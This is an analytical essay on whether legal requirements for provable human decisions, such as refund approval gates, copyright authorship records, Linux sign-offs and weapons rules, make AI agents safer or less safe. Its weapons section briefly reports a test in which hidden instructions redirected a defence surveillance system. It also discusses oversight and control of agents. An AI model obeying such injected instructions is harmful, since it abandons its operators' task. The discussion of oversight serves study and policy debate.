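# Legal demands for attributable human control and the safety of AI agent designs

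## What it means to show that a human decided

Attributable human control means that an outsider, such as a court or a regulator, can establish that a named person made or authorised a decision. Laws on copyright, weapons, finance, data protection and artificial intelligence all require it in some form. The requirement has become harder to meet with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. A developer can meet it by having a person approve what the agent does. This may not make the agent any safer, and one worry is that developers who have to provide proof of human control will choose designs that prevent less harm than the alternatives.

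An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests, a common example in the industry. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses refund approval to illustrate work that suits an agent, but also lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person. The shop can build its agent in two ways.

In one version, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund. It then reaches an approval gate, where it cannot continue until a person, the reviewer, agrees. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review*, when the agent calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. The shop's application approves or rejects the pending item, and the agent resumes from where it stopped.

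In the other version, a manager sets a ceiling of, say, $500. Larger refunds go to staff, and nobody looks at the rest individually. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, a support agent with a $500 limit received a complaint about an $899 charge and opened a ticket for a billing administrator. For refunds within the ceiling, the shop relies on an automated check, meaning software that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person. The check could cover the customer's identity, the order, the refund policy for that item, eligibility, and payment of exactly the eligible amount, based on the rules for a retail refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of software that grades agents' work. The shop also holds each refund for three days before paying it, so that staff can still cancel it.

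Suppose the shop pays $90 to someone it owed nothing, and an auditor asks who decided. With the approval gate, the shop can produce a log entry showing who approved the refund and when. Without it, the shop can produce the manager's signature on the refund ceiling and the result of the automated check, but it can't name a person who decided on that refund. The gated design is more legible, meaning that an outsider can easily identify and verify its human decisions.

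The log entry does not show whether the reviewer read anything, and it may not even show whether there was a reviewer. OpenAI's documentation allows "a person or policy" to settle the pending item, and its sample program approves every item in a loop. The program is a demonstration and is unsuitable for production use, but software can evidently produce the pause and the record without any human judgment in between.

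The log also doesn't show which version loses less money. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers in China. Marketplaces there approve some refunds automatically, such as those below a price threshold, and send unresolved disputes to human reviewers. Buyers now use generative AI to fabricate photographs of mould on fresh food or cracks in a screen. These fakes can deceive people who judge by eye, and the merchants' detection tools are also becoming less effective. A reviewer who sees a convincing photograph approves the refund in good faith, and an automated check that relies on the same photograph does no better. Interviews can't measure a check's catch rate, the share of harmful actions it stops, so they don't show which version loses less money.

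### Less safe means more expected harm for the same work

A design is less safe than another if it produces more expected harm while doing the same work. The work has to be the same because an agent that refuses every refund loses nothing to fraud but is useless. Refusing honest customers is also a harm, but the arithmetic below leaves it out. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise use expected harm to evaluate an autonomous action.

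The shop's expected loss is the number of requests multiplied by the share that are wrongful, their average size, the share that the checks miss, and the share of the missed money that the shop cannot recover. In an invented example, the shop gets 10,000 requests a month, and 2% of them are wrongful, averaging $60 each, which puts $12,000 at risk. If the automated check stops half of the wrongful refunds and the three-day hold recovers 40% of the money that gets past it, the expected loss is $3,600 a month.

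| Design | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Approval gate, reviewer catches 30% | $8,400 |
| Approval gate, reviewer catches 80% | $2,400 |
| Automated check and three-day hold, no reviewer | $3,600 |
| Automated check and hold, plus a reviewer who catches 30% of what the check misses | $2,520 |

The gate on its own beats the automated version only if the reviewer catches more than 70% of wrongful refunds, but the log looks much the same whether the reviewer catches 30% or 80%. The added catch rate is the further share of harmful actions stopped when one check is added to another. In the last row, the reviewer's added catch rate is 15 percentage points. It would be zero if the reviewer caught only errors that the software had already blocked.

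### Attribution, control and automation bias

Attribution identifies who answers for a decision afterwards, and control depends on whether that person could have changed it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) sets a demanding standard for control: a person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify the plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". A person can have either attribution or control without much of the other. A reviewer with five seconds per refund is clearly answerable for each decision but has little control over it, while the manager who set the $500 ceiling has a good deal of control over the shop's losses but did not decide any particular refund.

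The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines good oversight by its results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality, and as "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A record that someone approved a decision is not evidence that the oversight was meaningful or effective.

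One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Automation bias is different from rubber-stamping, which means approving a decision without examining it closely enough to notice a serious error. A radiologist can study an image carefully and still defer to the machine. Allowing more time per case is an obvious remedy for rubber-stamping but may do little for automation bias.

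### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training. People who agree that an agent needs a human in the loop may therefore have different roles in mind for that human.

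In 2019, an EU expert group issued ethics guidelines that tried to distinguish three roles for humans overseeing AI. According to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, human-in-the-loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs, and a human in command oversees its overall activity and decides when to use it. The first role is defined by the capability to intervene, but someone who could have stopped a refund did not necessarily decide to issue it, so a law that requires proof of a decision may not accept proof of that capability.

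For agents, a simpler division is enough:

- **A person approves each action.** This is the shop's approval gate. The record ties a name to every refund.
- **A person monitors and can intervene.** A supervisor watches a dashboard of refunds and can freeze the agent. The record shows who was on duty and what they stopped, but says nothing definite about the refunds they let pass.
- **A person sets limits in advance.** The record ties a name to the rules, and software applies them.

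Real systems mix these. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range from a human who approves every action, through approval only at significant steps or only at critical ones (such as a payment above a set amount), to a human who only observes and may audit afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a hybrid in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it go through without a new request. That still counts as human approval, but the reviewer gives it before most of the actions it covers exist.

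Limits can also specify who authorised what. In a payroll system that IMDA describes, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential sets which employee records the agent may use, the thresholds for expense claims and the largest total transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. The director makes a dated, verifiable decision, but it covers a whole month of payments. Whether it counts as the human decision behind any single payment depends on the relevant law.

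### Three forms of legal demand

Some laws impose a duty to have a human involved. The text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to July 2026, is an example. It requires the design of high-risk AI systems to allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty falls first on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and some measures are left for the deployer, who uses it in its own work. Most of the article concerns what overseers must be able to do: understand the system, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, press stop. One paragraph goes further. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. There the law requires particular human acts, which a firm can log. (A shop's refund agent would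 normally fall outside the high-risk category.)

Other laws grant an exemption when a human takes part. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the restriction no longer applies. This gives firms a reason to add a reviewer regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers it a mistake to assume that human supervision makes a decision non-automated. If the human accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

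Finally, some rights exist only if a human made the relevant choices. The main example is copyright in the United States, which does not cover a work with no human author. Here the record of human decisions protects the firm's property, and preventing harm may not be at issue.

These demands create different incentives. A legislature that imposes a duty can also specify how good the oversight must be, as the AI Act tries to do. An exemption or a right usually depends on whether a human was sufficiently involved, and once a firm has met that threshold, a better reviewer brings it no further legal benefit. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, asks why human intervention confers legitimacy, and whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

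### The claim in four links

The claim that legal demands for attributable human control make agents less safe depends on four propositions:

1. The law rewards proof of a human decision.
2. Firms build what yields the proof.
3. The reviewer stops little harm.
4. The approval gate takes the place of something safer.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. The law might reward something other than approval of each action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) leaves open whether Article 14 of the AI Act can accommodate supervision or later audit, or whether the EU would have to amend it. If supervision is enough, the shop's manager with a ceiling and a dashboard may be as compliant as a reviewer who approves each action, and there is less pressure to require that approval.

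Firms also have reasons other than the law for their designs. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This is an engineering argument for a temporary gate, and it would hold even if no law existed. Reviewers are expensive and slow, which discourages firms from using them, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Firms may also want someone else to blame. The presence of a gate is therefore weak evidence that a law caused it.

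There is good reason to doubt that reviewers stop much. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another no longer pay close attention to what they approve. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. But a low rate can also be correct. In the shop above, where 2% of requests are wrongful, a perfect reviewer would reject only 2% of refunds. To tell that reviewer from one who approves nearly everything, the shop needs to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Both Mitchell and colleagues and EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommend this test.

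The proposition about replacement is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what a firm would have built otherwise. The EDPS plausibly suggests that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they assume that people will catch its errors. But a shop with an approval gate can also have a spending ceiling, an automated check and a three-day hold, and OpenAI's documentation presents automated checks and human review as parts of one system. If the shop keeps all of these and adds a reviewer who catches nothing, it wastes the reviewer's wages, but its expected losses stay the same. Those losses rise only if the shop dropped or loosened the other protections because it had the reviewer.

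## Copyright and the record of human authorship

US copyright protects only works with a human author, so anyone may copy what an AI system produces on its own. The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers works, has had to decide which kinds of human involvement count as authorship, and at least one company has built a product feature around its decision.

### Why approval does not make an author

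Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in an image, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because much of the Act makes sense only if the author is human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the appeals court expressly left open how much human direction is enough for copyright when a person uses AI as a tool, because Thaler claimed to have given none.

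In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count as the output's author, at least with the systems then generally available. Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as an idea that the machine then expresses. To illustrate this, it asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

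In the Office's view, repeatedly rewording a prompt does not make a user the author of the output. The Office compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, and effort is not a basis for copyright. The Office also rejected authorship by adoption, a theory advanced by some commenters on its inquiry, which holds that users become authors when they judge an output and accept it.

A reviewer at an approval gate has much the same role. By the Office's reasoning, a firm cannot acquire copyright in its agent's work by having an employee click "approve", even if the employee reviews the work carefully and the firm keeps a good log. Copyright is stricter here than the EU rule that exempts human-reviewed text from an AI label, because it requires a person to have controlled the result, and a record of who approved it is not enough.

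People can own copyright in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI-generated material. The Copyright Office, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office report on authorship AI* (2025), discusses tools that let a user mark one region of an image and regenerate only that region. These tools can give the user control over "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025) notes that arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough for copyright protection.

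ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI and copyright, doubts that anyone can distinguish this kind of editing from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, because the user of a regional editing tool also writes a prompt and accepts the output. But that user decides where each new part goes and keeps the rest of the image fixed, which someone who regenerates the whole image cannot do.

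### The dispute over 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* arose from the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time, giving him roughly 2,500 to choose from. He retouched his favourite in Photoshop, enlarged it, and applied to register the whole picture without mentioning AI. The Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture's prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair had attracted national press coverage. It offered to register Allen's own contributions if he disclaimed the rest, and refused the application when he declined.

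Allen argues mainly by comparison with photography. Photographers own their pictures even when part of what the camera captures is due to luck, and Allen argues that the Office holds AI users to a standard of precise control that it has never applied elsewhere. He also relies on a 1951 case about engravings, in which the court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that his motion also cites the prize as evidence that the work is not a "garden variety" image.

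The Office replies that it never doubted the picture's originality, only that Allen originated it. It argues that a photographer can choose the pose, light and background, and that an engraver who makes a mark when startled still makes it himself, whereas Allen supplied ideas and approved the result. To show how little a prompt determines, the Office cites a Midjourney example in which the words "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. It adds that the record contains no evidence that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

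The Office is more convincing than Allen about the details of the picture, but its comparison with dice goes too far. Rewording a prompt changes which images the model is likely to produce, and Allen presumably learned something from hundreds of failures. But he weakened his case by refusing to disclose the prompts. He said that would be like explaining a magic trick, and so nobody could check how closely the picture followed them.

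The court had not ruled by May 2026, when IP & Media Law Updates reported that both sides had finished their written arguments, and no decision appears to have followed. A win for Allen might only require the Office to reconsider his application. A win for the Office would also have limited reach, because the Office told the court that the case does not concern newer models, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Other disputes involve different amounts of human input. Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 over an image he made by having software repaint his own sunset photograph in the style of Van Gogh. At the other extreme, *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a fight over a cartoon character that took seven prompts to make.

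### A Single Piece of American Cheese

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, a company that sells an AI image editor, set out to find how little human work the Office would accept. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) describes how he made *A Single Piece of American Cheese*:

1. Keirsey entered a short prompt asking for fractured glass, faces and spaghetti hair. The software generated three images, and he chose one.
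2. He put it on a digital canvas and expanded it.
3. He marked a region and had the software regenerate it, a technique called inpainting. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, or about once every 17 seconds, adding a third eye and some melting cheese along the way.
4. The software saved each region he accepted as a separate layer.

The Office refused to register the image in August 2024 because it lacked the necessary human authorship. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video and an explanation of Keirsey's part in the work, according to a CNET report quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement* (2025). The Office registered the image on 30 January 2025.

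Keirsey's control over the image was the same in January as in August, since the editing was already over, but the proof of it had changed. Patry Copyright Blog considers the edits slight and attributes the reversal to Invoke's ability to show the choices behind them. The Office's letter supports that reading. Winshel, in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, reports that the Office described reviewing the video, which showed Keirsey selecting parts of the image and revising his prompts. However, the Office published its report on prompts and regional editing the day before the registration, so a change in its own thinking since August may also have contributed.

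The comparison with Allen also involves more than proof:

| | Allen | Keirsey |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | At least 624 prompts, then retouching | One initial prompt, a choice among three images, more than 35 regional edits |
| Claim | The whole picture | The selection, coordination and arrangement of its parts |
| Evidence of the process | A general description, with the prompts withheld | A video of the editing |
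| Outcome | Refusal | Refusal, then registration |

Keirsey claimed less than Allen did, leaving out the individual segments that the AI had generated. Allen could probably have registered his own retouching on similar terms. Keirsey's narrower right may prove weak because, as Winshel points out, no court has yet had to decide what it means to own an arrangement without owning the images in it.

Unlike the log entry in the refund shop, the video showed what the person changed. If Keirsey had only accepted finished images, a complete recording would have been evidence against his claim of authorship.

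### What the rule rewards in a tool

A developer whose customers want copyright has reason to offer regional editing, a choice among several outputs and a stored history of edits. Invoke already had the first two, which artists want anyway, so the law's influence is easier to see in the record-keeping. Invoke (2025) introduced Provenance Records when it announced the registration. The feature tracks the models, reference images and settings behind each image and embeds this information in the file. It is on by default, and the company planned to align it with "the specific documentation" that the Office requires.

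This is direct evidence that a firm will build tools that produce proof of human authorship, although it comes from one company's press release about a product it wanted to sell. The record also places almost no burden on the user and does not replace any safeguard.

An edit history is limited as proof of authorship because its layers record edits but not who made them. An agent that can operate an image editor could presumably mark 35 regions, choose among the results and produce a similar file. The Office would have trouble noticing, since it examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. Some applicants may find it easier to leave out their use of AI than to document their own part, though a court can later invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly claimed someone else's material.

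### Signing code and checking code

Copyright also covers computer programs, whose defects can do real damage, but protection does not depend on the qualities that make code safe. Copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", so it protects how a programmer wrote something and not what the program does. The Copyright Office does not judge quality when it registers a work, so a program with a security hole qualifies as easily as one without. A person who spends a week testing an agent's code does not become its author.

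Patent law has a similar gap. Guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment, and allows only people to be inventors. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who only builds and tests it does not qualify. Firms therefore have a reason to keep dated notes of who thought of what, but those notes need not include test results.

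The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, treat authorship and checking as separate matters. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. By adding this line, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the change and that they wrote it, took it from work under a suitable licence, or received it from someone who certified the same. The certificate does not cover whether the code works. The project adopted it in 2004, after the software company SCO sued IBM over code in Linux that SCO claimed to own.

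The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, ensure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. The sign-off does not show how much time the submitter spent on the code, and programmers who approve an agent's work all day may read little of it.

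Suppose an agent fixes a crash with a forty-line change that, in one rare case, frees the same block of memory twice, an error attackers can sometimes exploit. The developer skims the change and signs it. The record of authorship is now complete, with a name, a date and a certification of the right to submit, but the defect will enter the kernel unless something else stops it.

The kernel's developers ask for further checks when an AI assistant finds and fixes a bug. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then build the fix, confirm that it works and discard it if it doesn't. It must say what it could not test, and it may never send anything itself. These steps should catch a fix that doesn't stop the crash. They could miss the double release, because a test for the original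 crash might not reach the rare case, so human review still matters.

The stated reason for these instructions is that maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. The maintainers evidently do not accept a human signature as a substitute for testing. This is evidence against the idea that proof of a human decision displaces other protections, although the instructions show only what the project asks of contributors, not how many comply.

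A sign-off takes seconds and Invoke's software saves its history automatically, so neither takes much time away from testing. But if a firm had its staff rework an agent's code by hand to own it, they would have less time for testing, and rewriting code that already works can introduce new errors. The incentive to do this is probably weak, since a firm that runs its software on its own servers can protect the code by keeping it secret.

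## Weapons rules and the operator who authorises force

Rules on autonomous weapons also require human decisions, but here a careless approval can kill someone. The operator who authorises an attack is in much the same position as the reviewer in the refund shop, and sometimes has under a minute to decide.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without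 clarifying it.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. For the first approval, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it cannot, it will stop or request the operator's input. For the second approval, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that trained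 operators can understand its display and switch its functions off. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' reviews if the military need is urgent.

On paper, human judgment does not replace other protections. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews, which gives developers a reason to have an operator pick each target. The software may still find the targets, rank them and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator makes the selection. A click on the software's suggestion could be enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. The developer would then avoid the senior reviews but not the testing, which the directive also requires for semi-autonomous weapons.

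It is unclear whether any developer has responded to this incentive. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Developers may have been designing around the review, or nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed it. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anything has triggered the full review since.

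### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline fell that week. The department appears not to have published a revised text by early December.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) holds commanders accountable for how their forces use AI and requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the public text. A revision based on the order could therefore put more weight on supervision and less on approval, although the order does not require this.

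That month, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Less testing could do more damage than a weaker approval rule, because an operator with seconds to decide depends on the system being right.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement, but the June order to update the directive suggests that it was still in force.

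Congress may settle part of the question by statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's defence bill would require that human operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could learn more from these records than from a log of approvals, because they could see why the software chose a target as well as who approved it.

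### "Meaningful human control" and the UN talks

Campaigners for a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real decision, can intervene in time, and is accountable for the result.

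The United States has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that people can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon after studying the area may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody sees the target before the strike.

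Other governments mix the two vocabularies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British position as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". A 2025 draft from the UN expert group used a similar compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither wording specifies whether a person must approve each strike.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028,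 and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last hours of drafting. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold's newsletter is pro-treaty, but Jurist's report of the outcome is consistent with Løvold's account. The general laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but weapons designers have no agreed international standard of human control to build to.

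The United States and China have put even less in writing. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, both governments had published a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

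### Control at the moment of firing or beforehand

The wording matters to designers because a person can control a weapon when it fires or beforehand, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigns for "meaningful human control", has called for both human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks.

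Suppose an army wants a drone that destroys air-defence radars. In one design, the drone finds a radar and sends video to an operator, who selects the radar for attack. In the other, a commander allows the drone to attack one type of radar inside a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes, with at most two strikes, and nobody looks at the individual targets.

| | Operator selects each radar | Commander sets limits |
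|---|---|---|
| What the record shows | Who selected each target | Who set the type, area, time and number of strikes |
| If the enemy jams the radio link | The drone must give up the attack | The drone can continue |
| If an ambulance parks beside the radar | An attentive operator may notice | The drone attacks unless its software can recognise the ambulance |
| If the software mistakes other objects for radars | An inattentive operator may approve strike after strike | At most two wrong strikes |
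| Category under Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

The commander's limits do not count as selecting a target, because the directive specifies that a type of target is not a "specific target group". The second design therefore needs both senior reviews, while the first needs neither. The extra scrutiny is reasonable because the second drone depends entirely on its software once it is in the air. But the exemption does not depend on which design kills fewer civilians, so the exempt drone could be the more dangerous one if its operators approved nearly everything.

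The army could also use both methods, with an operator selecting targets within the commander's limits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A commander who no longer chooses each radar may still control how much damage the operation can do.

There is a little direct evidence that law determines which of these designs gets built. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in software engineering. One was an architect working on defence surveillance under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The researchers say this rules out a system that a human merely supervises, whatever the technology can do. The architect called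 the law the binding constraint and expected it to change quickly in an active conflict.

This supports the claim that firms build what the law demands, but it is one person's paraphrased opinion, and the country is unnamed. The same architect described a test in which hidden instructions made the system "talk about puppies instead of ships". The only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned. Repealing the law would not make such a system safe to leave unsupervised.

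### What happens when operators decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado gave no working identification signal, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

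The second aircraft was a US Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to do so. Anyone reading the log would see a human order before the launch, but the officer had not meant it as permission to fire.

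In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight and better identification of friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, and another approval step with the same information might have changed nothing. The inquiries cannot show what share of the system's errors operators caught, because they examined only the shots that went wrong, not the occasions when operators correctly held fire.

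In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. Early in the war, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

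The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The officers were describing what they did, which may have differed from the rules, so both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders have no public records that would settle the matter.

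If the officers are right, a human authorised each strike, but the checks could have removed very few of the errors. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was male would not show whether he was a militant.

A system like Lavender would probably not trigger the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, because it recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system. The House version of the defence bill is narrower and would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.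 Either change would bring scrutiny to the software the operator relies on.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

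A short familiarisation course might therefore make operators more deferential. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no military training and no lives at stake. The experiment is better evidence that deference varies with experience than of how often a trained crew would make the same mistake.

### Why require a human who makes mistakes

One reason to require a human decision, apart from accuracy, is that a person can be held legally responsible for it. The laws of war place duties on the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off the attack if they learn they were wrong. Nobody can prosecute a machine for neglecting those duties, and if no person made a relevant decision, a court may struggle to find anyone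 with the intent or knowledge that a war crime generally requires.

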